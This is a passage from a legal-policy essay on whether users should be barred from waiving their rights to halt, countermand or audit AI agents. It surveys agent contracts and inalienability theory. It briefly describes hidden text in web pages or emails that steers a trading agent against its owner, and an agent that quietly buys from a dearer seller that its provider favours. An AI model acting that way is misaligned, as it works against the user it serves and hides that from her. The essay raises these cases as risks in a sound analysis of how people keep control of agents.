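# Should users be unable to contract away their power to override or halt AI agents?

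## What would it mean to sign away the power to stop an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as purchases, trades or messages, without the user approving each step. For example, an agent with access to a payment card can buy the shoes that a chatbot could only recommend. Most people who use an agent get it from a company under standard terms of service, which they can't negotiate. Those terms could include a promise by the user not to stop the agent, change its instructions or see the record of what it did. The question is whether the law should enforce such a promise. If a legislature decides it should not, it could ban the promise or let users take it back at any time.

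Agents of this kind are ordinary consumer products. In May 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood began letting customers' own agents trade shares and spend on a virtual credit card (Robinhood, 2026). One of the company's examples is an instruction to buy a newly released sneaker whenever the price drops below $300 (Fortune, 2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) examines 30 prominent agents. It includes only products that can work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded instructions.

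The user is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. The provider is the company that supplies the agent and writes its terms. A counterparty is someone who deals with the user through the agent, such as a seller or a lender. Outsiders have no dealings with the user but may still be harmed by what the agent does. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model agents that work inside people's online accounts. They point out that some of the burden of this automated activity, such as system load or leaked data, falls on the website, its other users and counterparties rather than on the provider.

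Agency law, the body of law about people who act for others, calls the user the principal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, quote its standard American definition, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". They also warn against taking the comparison with human agents too far. A human agent agrees to serve and can be sued for overstepping, and neither is true of software.

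"The provider" may be more than one company. Robinhood's customers can connect an AI company's agent to their Robinhood accounts, so one firm runs the model and another holds the money. A user who wants to stop the agent may need both firms to act.

### Halt, countermand, audit

"Stopping" an agent covers three powers. Halting an agent means stopping it from taking further actions. Countermanding means replacing or canceling an instruction while the agent goes on working. Auditing means inspecting a record of what the agent did and the instructions it acted on. "Stop right" is short for the user's legal rights to do all three.

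Robinhood's product offers some version of each. A customer can halt the agent by disconnecting it with one tap, and can follow its trades in an activity feed, which is at least the start of an audit. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* also lists a tool for cancelling an open order, so a customer can have the agent cancel one purchase and continue with the rest.

Many products do not bundle the three. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, and none for four that run autonomously. Users could not easily intervene in or steer five of the 30 once a task had begun. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they hit a usage limit. Some business platforms only allowed stopping every agent at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. These figures come from public documents up to the end of 2025, and the researchers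 did not test the products, so some may have controls that the documents don't mention. Still, the pattern makes it hard to treat the power to stop as a single feature that a product either has or lacks.

A contract can split the powers in the same way. Suppose the terms let a user halt her agent whenever she likes but make the activity log the provider's confidential property. She can stop the agent but will never learn whether she needed to. If the terms instead let her see everything but halt the agent only at the end of the month, she can see it losing her money but can't stop it until then. A shop that may halt its agent but not countermand its decisions must shut down all its automated sales to correct one mispriced item. A user who may countermand decisions but not halt the agent can cancel orders one at a time, but the agent can probably place them faster than she can cancel them.

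Giving up audit would be a mistake, though it looks like the least important of the three and may be the one users would surrender most readily. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user asks for an item at under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, so she sees no reason to complain. Without a record of the offers the agent passed over, she wouldn't know to use her power to halt it, however firmly the law protects that power.

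### How a halt works

An agent's model only produces text. The legal scholar Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that when a model "sends" an email, it outputs a request, which a separate, conventional program with access to the mail account carries out. Stopping that program, or blocking the accounts or the credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open the accounts), can therefore halt the agent no matter what text the model keeps producing.

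To stop an agent, a user would first pause the task or disconnect the agent. B2Broker's *Full-access safety*, a guide for customers who let an agent trade on their accounts, recommends this as the fastest control because the agent immediately stops making new calls to the trading system. But disconnecting happens at the agent's end, so the trading account would still accept the agent's credentials.

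So the second step is to withdraw the agent's permission through the account itself. Agents usually work with an access token, a temporary digital pass that the account accepts in place of a password. Once the customer revokes her consent, the agent cannot get a new token, but it may still have the old one, and B2Broker says it cannot void a token already in use. The third step is to wait for that token to expire. B2Broker keeps the lifetime short for this reason, and it tells customers to both disconnect and revoke consent to be certain.

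Token expiry is a crude safeguard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token can remain valid after the task is complete or expire partway through it.

The last and messiest step is dealing with instructions the agent has already sent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. The user must ask the service that received the request to cancel it, and that service has its own rules and deadlines. Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order* tells customers with an order waiting for the Nasdaq opening, usually at 9:30 in the morning, to cancel before 9:25. If a user halts her agent at 9:27, the agent stops, but its order to buy shares may well still be filled at 9:30.

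Sometimes nobody knows at first whether an instruction went through. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item whose purchase request times out. The shop may have completed the sale or never received the request. If the agent tries again, the user may end up with two items. Revoking the agent's permission prevents a second attempt, but the user still won't know whether the first succeeded until she asks the shop.

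The longer an agent's task, the more arrangements remain in place when a user stops it. The agent may have handed part of the work to another program, scheduled a job for next week or reserved goods with a supplier. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes signals that a user might take as proof that an agent has stopped. An acknowledged cancellation means that some system accepted the request, the end of a process means that one program has closed, and a revoked token means that one token no longer works. All three can be true while a message waiting in another company's queue still completes a purchase.

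Halting an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as filling an order or sending an email. To get her money back, the user needs another remedy, such as a refund, a return or an opposite trade at the current market price, and her claim is usually against the counterparty. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Unwinding the completed trades is slow and costly, and it never reverses everything.

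The value of the power to halt depends heavily on when the user can use it. A clause that requires 24 hours' notice limits the user only slightly if the agent orders groceries once a week, but if the agent trades every minute, the same clause gives up nearly all of that power.

### Four ways to lose the power

In contract law, a waiver is an agreement by which a person gives up a right in advance. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, while a non-waivable right survives any agreement to give it up. A law that let users halt their agents "unless the contract provides otherwise" would be a default rule, and a provider could displace it with one sentence in its terms. That sentence would have no effect if the law let users halt their agents "notwithstanding any agreement", because the right would then be non-waivable.

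An express waiver is the plainest way to lose the power. The user agrees, in words, that she will not halt the agent for six months, or that she will not ask for its records. Anyone who reads the contract can find the clause, and a court can refuse to enforce it. (What providers' terms actually contain is a separate matter.)

A contract can have a similar effect if it leaves the user the right to halt the agent but charges her a fee or penalty each time she does. Some charges are fair, because stopping a task midway can leave the provider with real expenses. But a $500 charge for halting an agent that spends $200 a month would deter nearly everyone. There is no obvious figure at which a charge becomes a waiver, so these charges are harder to police than a clause that explicitly takes the right away.

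A provider can also build the product without a stop control. The user then signs nothing away, because the contract doesn't mention stopping the agent. The four agents for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop may be examples. A right to halt the agent would not help the owner of such a product much unless the law also required someone to build a way to halt it.

Finally, only the provider may hold the control, so the user has to ask and the provider's staff decide whether and when to act. Robinhood's support team, for instance, can review what a customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. Robinhood's customers also have their own activity feed, but if a provider dropped the feed and kept the internal review, users could get an audit only by requesting one. Even a willing provider may have only partial control. Perez observes that the developer, the company that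 deploys the agent and the operator of the underlying infrastructure can each stop part of a system, but none of them can stop all of it.

A law that only voided waivers would address the first of these routes and leave providers free to use the other three. Drafters of a non-waivable right to halt must also decide what the provider has to build, who may operate it and what the provider may charge. Even a law that settled these points might not make agents stop in practice.

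### Three cases

In the first case, a family gives a shopping agent a virtual card with a monthly limit and tells it to keep the kitchen stocked. The provider's standard terms, which nobody in the family has read, say that standing orders run to the end of each billing month and that the family may not interrupt them. The sums are small, but the agent can still overpay. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. The family got nothing it can identify in return for the clause and would probably have rejected it if asked.

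The trading agent is different because its user wants the lock. She has given her agent a standing instruction, similar to an example in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, to buy $100 of a certain stock every time it falls 2% or more in a day. In the last crash she sold everything near the bottom, and she expects to panic again. So she asks the provider for a version that she cannot halt or override for a year. This is self-binding, the deliberate restriction of one's own later choices. She understands the term and chose the product because of it. But the lock would stop her from intervening whether she was panicking or had noticed a real fault. B2Broker warns that a web page or an email can contain hidden text that gets a trading agent to act against its owner. If that happened in month three, she would be unable to halt the agent to protect her savings.

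In the third case, a small firm uses an agent to collect its invoices. The agent sends reminders to customers, takes their payments and passes an agreed share to a lender, which has advanced the firm money against those invoices. Because the lender relies on the agent for repayment, it has asked the firm to promise not to halt the agent or redirect the payments until the loan is repaid, in exchange for a lower interest rate. Both sides are businesses, and both gain. If the firm could halt the agent despite its promise, the lender would bear the loss, and the next firm to ask for such a loan might pay more for it or not get it. But the agreement also exposes the firm's customers, who never consented to it. If the agent began to bill them twice, the firm would urgently need to stop it but would have promised the lender not to.

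## What do agent contracts say today?

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (version of November 13, 2026) covers the company's personal agents, called dots. The user decides what access, authority and instructions a dot gets, and she is responsible for what it does on her behalf. She must supervise it as closely as the task and its possible consequences require, which includes setting limits and reviewing its actions and messages. If it buys things, she must monitor her accounts and promptly report errors to her bank or payment company.

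Section 14 gives the user no right to halt, override or audit a dot, although she can hardly supervise it without all three. It also makes her responsible for transactions on her behalf, with no exception for those that go through after she has tried to stop the agent. Payment law may limit what she owes. Her contract also includes OpenAI's general terms of use and separate terms for payments from a ChatGPT wallet.

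Two other clauses come closer to the right to stop an agent. Users can control whether an outside app is on in their workspace, and administrators of some business accounts "may be able to" see logs of how people use the service. These clauses describe what the product lets people do, but they don't oblige OpenAI to keep the control or the logs available.

### Supervision as the user's duty

Users of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, can give an agent the credentials to operate it. Consensys' *Terms of Use* (last updated June 2026) require a MetaMask user to monitor any agent she authorizes and, where applicable, "promptly revoke" its permissions. Stopping the agent is therefore a duty she owes the company, and she breaches the terms if she is too slow. She must also cover the company's losses from claims about her breaches, so a late revocation could cost her more than the agent spent.

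The user's duty to revoke permissions gives her an argument that Consensys can't also forbid her to revoke them. But that argument helps her less if the control exists and fails. Consensys's terms make her responsible for all activity under her account except where the company's own breach of the agreement caused the problem. The terms don't promise a working way to revoke an agent's permissions, so a broken control is not obviously a breach, and she probably bears the loss. If the contract guaranteed that she could halt the agent, the same failure would be a breach, and she could claim at least part of the loss from the company, up to the contract's liability cap.

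Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (May 11, 2026) puts heavier duties on users of its tools for agents that hold and spend digital currency. A user is solely responsible for her agents, including any that her agents create. She must set spending controls, watch her wallet for unintended transactions and deal with problems "immediately". Circle may offer its own spending limits, but it doesn't guarantee that they will catch every unintended transaction. If the amount of a payment is unknown when she authorizes it, the limit may not work, and she may only get an email afterwards. Confirmed blockchain transactions are irreversible, so a user who notices a mistake after confirmation may have no way to get her money back from the network.

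Other companies put the same idea more briefly. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) summarizes changes that took effect on October 9, including a clarification that users are responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf. According to AiNews' *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*, the terms of Moltbook, Meta's social platform for AI agents, make people solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* similarly leave business customers to decide where a person should review the model's output before they use it.

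The most systematic survey of such terms comes from Loyal Agents, a project that wants agent providers to accept defined duties towards their users. It examined the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood on April 19, 2026, and sorted them into four categories:

- terms that expressly deny that the provider is the user's agent or owes her a fiduciary duty (a duty to put her interests first)
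- terms that shift risk to the user without accepting any duty of loyalty, which the project calls "implicit risk allocation"
- terms that do neither to any great extent
- terms in which the provider accepts specific duties, such as care, obedience or asking for confirmation

All four products fell into the second category, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. Express denials did appear in business contracts. Loyal Agents also recorded low caps on some providers' liability. Google's terms capped its liability at $200 or a year's fees, whichever was greater, and xAI's at $100 or the fees paid.

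None of the four providers in the survey accepted a duty of obedience, which would come close to a promise that the user can override her agent. But the survey classified duties and risks and did not look for rights to halt or audit, so it can't settle whether any provider grants them. It also covers only the terms available at the time. The Google terms dated from May 2024, and OpenAI has since published its November terms for dots.

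### Stopping as a product feature

Companies say much more about stopping agents in their announcements than in their contracts. In its launch announcement, Robinhood advertised that customers could use its disconnect button or delete an agent's virtual card at any time. Customers can also set a monthly spending limit and require their approval for every card purchase, which reduces the damage an agent can do before anyone stops it.

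Robinhood is more guarded in the disclosures at the bottom of the same announcement, where it warns that AI-driven trading may move quickly and be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It adds that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect, and that customers must make sure their agents are working as intended. The advertisement and the warning can both be accurate, because the customer has to notice a problem before she disconnects the agent, and by then it may have traded many times.

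Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the September announcement of the company's personal agent, goes further on audit than the other documents. It describes a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, which could let a user cancel a purchase before it happens. Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email. It keeps working after users close the app, and although they can disconnect individual services at any time, Meta doesn't mention a control that stops everything at once.

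These descriptions are of products at launch, which companies can later redesign. Consensys, for example, reserves the power to change or remove functions of its services. Such a clause could let a provider require users to contact support to stop an agent, or remove the stop control altogether, without asking them to agree to new terms.

### A contract that says "at any time"

The closest thing to a contractual right to halt an agent is in Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, an undated, publicly posted contract for employees testing one of the company's unreleased agents. It covers stopping the agent in more detail than the other contracts do. But it doesn't show what the public will sign, and a tester's ordinary customer agreements prevail if they conflict with it.

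Under Robinhood's test agreement, the tester may turn off automated trading "at any time". To do so, she has to switch on trade approvals, which make the agent ask before each trade, and pause or delete her automations, which are tasks that can run as often as every minute. But according to an earlier clause, trade approvals may be unavailable or faulty during the test. If they are, she could still pause the automations but might be unable to make the agent ask before its other trades. She also remains bound by orders the agent has already submitted, which Robinhood accepts no obligation to cancel.

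The clause follows a passage in which the tester accepts that she may miss prices, disclosures and confirmations while the agent trades without her. Her freedom to switch back to ordinary trading helps to show that she chose to miss them. Later in the agreement, Robinhood says that if she is dissatisfied, her only remedy is to stop, unless her customer agreement gives her another. Robinhood therefore uses her power to halt the agent mostly as a reason why it owes her nothing.

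A contract can plainly state a user's right to stop. Consensys tells customers who stake cryptocurrency (commit it to help run a blockchain network in return for rewards) that they may stop at any time, but warns that withdrawing the money can take hours or days. Its section on AI agents includes no such statement. Companies also explicitly reserve their own power to stop. Consensys can suspend users immediately if it decides their use poses a security risk, and Circle can delay or suspend an agent's requests at its discretion without being responsible for the resulting losses.

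### Clauses that make it hard to leave

Canceling a contract is different from halting an agent, but a clause that restricts one can look like it restricts the other. The most direct example is in the terms of Together AI, which hosts AI models that other companies build products on. The terms, updated on May 19, 2026, include: "You may not cancel or terminate this Agreement without our express written consent."

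Together AI's agreement lasts until the customer stops using the service or the company ends it, so a customer whose agent runs on one of these models can apparently halt the agent by no longer sending requests to the model. ConductAtlas' *No User-Initiated Termination*, an entry on a site that monitors terms of service, labels the termination clause in the same paragraph unique among 352 platforms and treats it as a bar on leaving without permission. That reading is too strong, or at least incomplete, because the clause doesn't commit the customer to keeping an agent running. The clause is still harsh, and the customer can't easily get out of paying, since the contract makes payment obligations non-cancelable and fees non-refundable.

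Consensys's terms have a milder imbalance. The company may end a paid plan for any reason on 30 days' notice, but the paying customer has no matching right. A customer without a paid plan may end the agreement whenever she likes by "ceasing use". That is simple if she uses the service herself, but if she has an agent, she may have to halt it first. If the agent still has her credentials and keeps making transactions, the company can argue that her use has not ceased, because she is responsible for what the agent does with them.

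### Are there any express waivers?

Neither the OpenAI and Consensys terms described above nor Robinhood's test agreement requires the user to promise not to halt an agent. These are only a few documents, mostly for consumer products with published terms. If a lender made a small firm promise not to halt its invoice agent, the promise would be in a private loan agreement that a survey of websites would not find. Express waivers may therefore exist, but there is no sign that they are a standard term for consumers, so a law against them would, for now, be mainly preventive.

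Providers probably have a selfish reason for leaving out clauses that waive the user's power to stop her agent. A company that holds the user responsible for everything her agent does wants to be able to argue that she could have stopped it, and a waiver would weaken that argument. A lender or seller that profits from the agent's continued operation and has no responsibility for its mistakes has less reason to avoid waivers, which is one reason to expect the first serious ones to come from counterparties.

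If a provider did change its mind, it could act quickly. Consensys may modify its terms at its sole discretion, and a user who keeps using the service accepts the new version whether or not she has read it. Under Circle's terms, if an agent accepts those terms or enters into another agreement through the platform, the user is bound as if she had agreed herself. On its face, that would let an agent agree to a clause that prevents her from halting it, a situation contract law has rarely had to deal with. A court might refuse to enforce the clause, but the user would have to go to court to challenge it.

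Some contracts already recognize rights that users can't give up. Consensys accepts that consumer protection law overrides its terms where they conflict, for consumers in Britain and the European Union. X tells users there that its choice of Irish law does not remove protections that their own country makes non-waivable. A non-waivable right to halt an agent could take effect under clauses like these without changes to the contract.

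The main gap in these contracts is that they rarely require the company to provide a working way to stop the agent. A law that only voided waivers would not fill that gap. If a MetaMask user's revocation control failed, she would have no claim under such a law, because she never waived her power to stop the agent.

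## Why does the law ever forbid people to give up a right?

The law usually lets people sell or give away what they have, such as a watch. Porat and Sugarman (2019) argue in *Limited Inalienability Rules* that this freedom serves the owner's autonomy and welfare, and that restricting it usually makes a right worth less to her and to everyone else. Anyone who wants users to keep the power to stop an AI agent, whatever they sign, therefore has to explain why this power should be an exception.

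American law already forbids people to sell many things, including their votes, their kidneys and their claims to unemployment benefits. Legal scholars have offered several reasons for such rules, and some apply to AI agents much better than others do.

### Three ways to protect a right

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) sets out three kinds of rule that protect a right, a scheme that most later writers use. Its example is a house that belongs to a man called Taney. Under a property rule, a neighbor who wants the house must offer a price that Taney accepts, and Taney may refuse every offer. Under a liability rule, the government can take the house for a public purpose without his consent, but it must pay a value that a public body sets. Under a rule of inalienability, the law won't uphold a sale that Taney agreed to while drunk, even though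 both sides wanted it. All three rules apply to the same house, so a right can be inalienable in some circumstances and freely saleable in others.

The power to halt an agent could have any of these protections. Under a property rule, a provider that wanted an agent the user couldn't halt would need her agreement, and might offer her a discount to get it. A liability rule would let the provider keep the agent running against her wishes if it paid her what a court thought the lost control was worth. Under an inalienability rule, her promise not to halt the agent would have no legal effect.

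A liability rule would be of little use here. Calabresi and Melamed recommend it mainly where bargaining is too expensive, as when a town wants to build a park on land with 1,000 separate owners and some hold out for more money. A provider and a user already have a contract, so they can negotiate a price for the power to halt. The serious choice is therefore between letting the user sell that power and refusing to enforce the sale.

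Under ordinary contract law, courts often make a person who breaks a promise pay damages instead of forcing her to keep it. A user who had promised not to halt her agent might therefore expect to halt it anyway and pay for the loss. But if the provider controls the switch, she may not have that choice. The provider can leave the agent running, and she would have to go to court to make it stop.

### Selling, giving, waiving and losing

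Bans on parting with a right vary in what they forbid. A living person may donate a kidney but not sell it. An insolvent person may sell a valuable painting but not give it away, because a gift would leave less for creditors. Artists can waive certain rights over the integrity of their work, but they can't sell those rights to anyone else.

For AI agents, the relevant ban is on waiver, because a user can give up her power to halt an agent without anyone else acquiring it. A ban on sale alone would, oddly, cancel the small firm's promise to its lender, made in return for a lower interest rate, but leave the family bound by a clause in its shopping agent's terms even though it got nothing in return.

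Even a non-waivable right can be lost. According to Law & Liberty's *What Use Is an "Inalienable" Right?*, "inalienable" restricts what the holder may give away but doesn't settle when someone else may take the right from her. The legal theorist Randy Barnett, whom Block quotes, defines an inalienable right as one that the holder's consent alone can't extinguish or transfer, so other events may still end it. An American author who has transferred her copyright can take it back after 35 years despite any agreement to the contrary, but she loses the chance if she doesn't act within the following five years. A legislature could similarly let the right to see an agent's records lapse after a few years, or allow a court to suspend a user's power to halt the agent, without making either right waivable.

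### What users don't know when they sign

One objection to any ban is that users who dislike the terms can decline the agent, and if enough people refuse to buy an agent they can't halt, providers will stop offering it. Calabresi and Melamed describe the ideal version of this process, in which people with perfect knowledge and no bargaining costs keep trading until no further deal could help one of them without hurting another, but they add that nobody believes real markets work this way.

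Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985) treats many bans on transfer as a second-best answer to such market failures. According to Fennell's *Adjusting Alienability*, Rose-Ackerman turns to a ban when the straightforward remedy is unavailable or too expensive. If users don't know what they are giving up, the straightforward remedy is to tell them. Porat and Sugarman doubt that this works with standard forms, because people either don't read the forms or don't understand their future consequences.

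How poorly informed users are depends on which power they give up. A clause such as "you may not stop this agent before the end of the month" is easy to understand once someone points it out. The user may misjudge how likely she is to need the power, but if her agent buys groceries on a card with a monthly limit, she can work out the most she could lose. A prominent warning might protect her nearly as well as a ban. The power to countermand the agent is harder to value in advance, because she would have to guess which of her instructions it will misread.

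The best argument for protecting audit is that users often lack the information to judge their agents. Buyers normally learn about bad terms by living with them, and then they complain or switch. A user without the record of what her agent did may never discover that it overpaid, so she doesn't leave or warn anyone, and the provider loses no business. Telling her to decline the agent doesn't solve the problem, because she lacks the information that would make her want to.

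This argument also applies to some firms. A bakery that clicks through a provider's standard terms probably knows no more about them than a family does. A firm that has negotiated a loan clause with its lender, perhaps with a lawyer's help, has a much weaker claim to be released from it. So how the parties made the contract is a better guide to whether the argument applies than whether the user is a person or a company.

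Some bans assume that people choose badly even when they are well informed. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two versions of this idea. In "self paternalism", people bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses does when he has himself tied to the mast. In "true paternalism", other people decide what is good for someone, believing they know better than she does. The investor who wants a trading agent she can't halt for a year is in Ulysses' position, so self-paternalism is a reason to enforce her promise. A ban on such promises would have to rest on true paternalism or some other ground, and whether true paternalism is acceptable is a separate moral question.

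### Who gains from a ban

Rose-Ackerman also allows bans that serve particular distributive goals. The closest parallel in Calabresi and Melamed is a ban on clauses that free a seller from liability for defective products. The ban helps buyers who are injured by a defect but leaves other buyers worse off, because they pay a higher price for protection they didn't use.

A ban on waiving the stop right would probably move money in the same way, from users who never need to stop their agents to users who do. This resembles compulsory insurance more than a transfer from companies to consumers. The ban would favor poorer users if an agent's mistakes hurt them more, which is plausible, since a duplicate $300 order matters more to someone with $400 in the bank. But poorer users might also most want the discount for waiving the right. Of the three powers, audit would shift the most money if users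 couldn't waive it, because a user often needs the record to prove that she is owed a refund.

Distribution alone is a weak reason to forbid people to give up a right. A provider that loses one harsh term can raise its price, and a user who finds the deal too expensive can still shop without an agent. The argument would be stronger if people needed an agent to deal with their bank or landlord. It hardly applies to a contract between a lender and a firm, because there is no general reason to favor either.

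Rose-Ackerman describes how a government can also use such restrictions to direct a benefit to people it can't identify. It attaches a condition that bothers those people less than it bothers everyone else. For example, a rule against reselling granted land deters speculators but hardly troubles people who mean to farm. This approach does not work for AI agents, because a non-waivable right to halt them is most inconvenient for people who want to bind themselves or to borrow on better terms, and there is no good reason to drive those people away.

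Calabresi and Melamed warn that someone always gains from a ban on bargaining, whatever reason its supporters give. In the market for AI agents, those who gain could include established providers that already have good stop controls and would like the law to burden their cheaper rivals.

### Rights that are part of a person

Margaret Jane Radin's *Market-Inalienability* (1987) argues, in Porat and Sugarman's summary, that some things, such as a person's sexuality, friendships and moral commitments, are so bound up with the self that putting a price on them does harm. One of her arguments is that some people who appear to sell such things freely have no real choice. Courts can't reliably identify them, so it may be better to ban all the sales than to enforce the coerced ones by mistake. Another is that allowing sales of something can drive out the unpaid version. If everyone could buy affection,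 nobody could trust that it was freely given.

Radin's argument has more force for an agent that writes messages than for one that orders groceries or manages a stock portfolio. Control over a grocery order is not part of anyone's identity, and control over a portfolio hardly is. But suppose a woman has promised not to halt an agent that answers her friends and her estranged brother in her name. They will hold her to words she would never have chosen. The power to halt the agent would protect her standing with people she cares about. She also needs the power to countermand, so she can correct what the agent is about to send, and the power to audit, so she can find out what it has told her brother. The argument does not extend to a firm, which has no self to protect in Radin's sense.

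Radin (2017) applies the idea to fine print in a later essay, *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*. She argues that companies which routinely use standard contracts to strip people of their background legal rights are treating as merchandise some rights that should never be for sale. This describes the family's shopping terms quite well, and it doesn't require groceries to have deep personal meaning. However, it only condemns waivers of rights that should never be for sale. Someone still has to show that the right to halt an agent is one of them, and the argument from poor information is more useful for that.

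### Rights that people collect for leverage

Fennell looks at an earlier moment, when someone decides whether to acquire a right. She considers things people may normally sell, such as patents and internet domain names. Some buyers acquire a patent they never intend to use, wait until another company has built a product around it, and then demand a large payment. If the law restricted resale, these buyers would have less reason to acquire the patent, and it would more often go to people who wanted to use it.

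The law would give every user the power to halt an agent, so users wouldn't acquire it in order to resell it. But those who collect promises *not* to halt might behave like patent speculators. A provider could put such a promise in its standard terms, where it costs nothing to obtain, and later charge each user $20 to be released from it. A ban on waiver would remove the incentive to write the clause. The same goes for audit, since a provider could hide the log and then sell access to it. The danger is smaller with countermanding, though a provider could charge for each correction.

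This argument doesn't depend on users being ignorant or weak, so it can justify protecting firms as well. It is stronger the more a user has at stake by the time the provider asks for money. Someone who can close her account and replace the agent in ten minutes has little to fear. A company that runs all its invoicing through one agent is in a much worse position, and by then it is too late to decline the agent. The argument doesn't count against the lender's clause, however, because the lender wants repayment and gave a lower rate for the promise.

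### When the agent harms someone else

The most widely accepted reason to restrict a transfer is that it harms outsiders. Calabresi and Melamed imagine that Taney sells his land to a polluter, which lowers the value of the land around it. The neighbors could pay him not to sell, but there are many of them, and each would rather let the others pay. The state could instead tax the sale by the amount of the damage, but if nobody would pay so high a tax, Calabresi and Melamed think it simpler to forbid the sale. They extend the reasoning to distress, since people may suffer from knowing that others have sold themselves into slavery. Few people are likely to suffer in a similar way from knowing that a stranger can't halt her shopping agent.

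Richard Epstein's *Why Restrain Alienation?* (1985), a response to Rose-Ackerman, treats preventing harm to outsiders as the main reason for such restrictions. In the passages that Fennell quotes, Epstein presents them as a substitute for acting directly against misuse when that is costly and uncertain. Guns and drugs are among his examples, since restricting sales can be easier than catching every buyer who later does harm.

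Agents can harm outsiders. The small firm's invoice agent might bill customers twice, and a badly set up shopping agent might flood a website with requests. A user's right to halt an agent is poor protection for people whose interests differ from the user's, because the user can choose not to use it. If courts refused to enforce the firm's promise to its lender, the firm would be free to halt the invoice agent but wouldn't have to, and it may be in no hurry because it receives the extra money.

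The customers need a different remedy, such as a legal duty on the firm or the provider to stop the agent once either learns of the double billing. The law could also give the power to stop the agent to someone other than the user, such as a payment company or a regulator. In Epstein's terms these are direct remedies, and they should come first if they work. The law could also make the firm pay for the harm, which would give it a reason to keep control of its agent without restricting which contracts the firm may sign.

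Harm to outsiders does support a narrow ban. If the law requires a firm to stop a harmful agent, it can't also let a lender sue the firm for breaking a promise not to stop it, at least while the harm lasts. This holds for firms of every size. It doesn't matter that the firm could have declined the agent, because its customers never had that choice. But harm to outsiders doesn't justify voiding the rest of the promise. The firm could be free to halt the agent when the agent bills people twice, but not when the firm merely wants to keep money it owes the lender.

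Countermanding would often be better, since the firm could cancel the duplicate invoices while legitimate payments continued to reach the lender. But the firm could use the same power to redirect those payments to itself. Concern for outsiders therefore justifies a power to correct the harmful act, which is much narrower than a general power to change the agent's instructions.

Customers may need the agent's records to prove what happened, but the firm's right to audit those records doesn't give customers access to them. The firm may even prefer not to look if knowing about a problem would oblige it to act. To protect outsiders, the law would have to require the provider to keep records and let the right people see them.

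Halting an agent can also hurt outsiders. If an elderly man's agent pays his carer every Friday and he halts it on Thursday, she goes without her wages. Anyone who argues from harm to outsiders that users shouldn't be able to give up the power to halt an agent has to count these cases too.

### A right the holder can always take back

Porat and Sugarman propose a rule they call limited inalienability, which is a middle course between enforcing a waiver and banning it. A person may transfer or give up her right, but she can later revoke the deal without penalty if she returns what she received for it. She can't sign away this power to revoke.

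Their main illustration is paid surrogacy, which most jurisdictions forbid. Under their rule, a woman could agree to carry a child for a fee and still change her mind up to a certain point, perhaps the birth. They also find the rule in existing law. An American defendant who has agreed to plead guilty can withdraw for any reason until the court accepts the plea. Similarly, an author can reclaim her copyright after 35 years, employees may quit, and some consumers may return a purchase.

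The rule works by giving people time to reconsider. After signing, a person may learn new facts, or her circumstances or values may change. She may also discover how the arrangement feels in practice, which Porat and Sugarman consider especially hard to predict. Outsiders can also object. Customers whom an agent had billed twice could complain to the firm, and the firm would be free to act.

When people can't give up a right, the other party behaves differently too. An employer that trains people for a dangerous three-year project loses its investment if they quit, so it has a reason to explain the dangers before hiring them and to pay them well. But Porat and Sugarman concede that this pressure disappears when the other party knows that people are very unlikely to back out. An AI provider whose users never read its terms may also feel no such pressure.

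They also admit that the buyer may spend money in reliance on the deal and lose it when the seller revokes, and that a seller can exploit this by waiting until the buyer is vulnerable and then demanding more. To limit the damage, a legislature could shorten the period for revoking, require proof that circumstances have changed, or make the seller cover some of the buyer's losses. But if the seller must pay full contract damages, the rule differs little from ordinary contract law, which already provides them.

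For the family with the shopping agent, limited inalienability works about as well as a ban. They can take back the power to halt whenever they notice the problem, and they have nothing to return. It works badly for the lender, because the firm could accept the lower interest rate and then threaten to halt the agent unless the lender reduced the rate again. It is no better for the investor who expects to panic, since she could undo the lock just when she wanted it to hold. A change of heart is a good reason to revoke in most of the cases that Porat and Sugarman discuss, but the investor wants the lock to protect her from her own change of heart.

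Agents' speed is a further difficulty. A surrogate has months to reconsider, but a user may have only a few minutes before an agent spends a month's budget. If users waive the power to halt an agent, being able to revoke that waiver is useful only if the revocation takes effect faster than the agent can act. If they waive the power to countermand instructions, the revocation has to take effect before the agent carries out the instruction they want to change.

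The right to audit needs different treatment, because a user who can't see the record of what the agent did may never find a reason to reclaim any right she gave up. If she reclaims the right to audit in June, she can't learn what the agent did in the spring unless the provider kept a log. A rule that let users give up audit and reclaim it later would therefore have to require the provider to keep the record in the meantime, even for users who had agreed not to see it.

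## Can a person make a human agent's authority irrevocable?

Someone who appoints a human agent can usually end his authority whenever she likes, even if she has promised in writing not to. Breaking the promise may cost her money, but the agent still has to stop.

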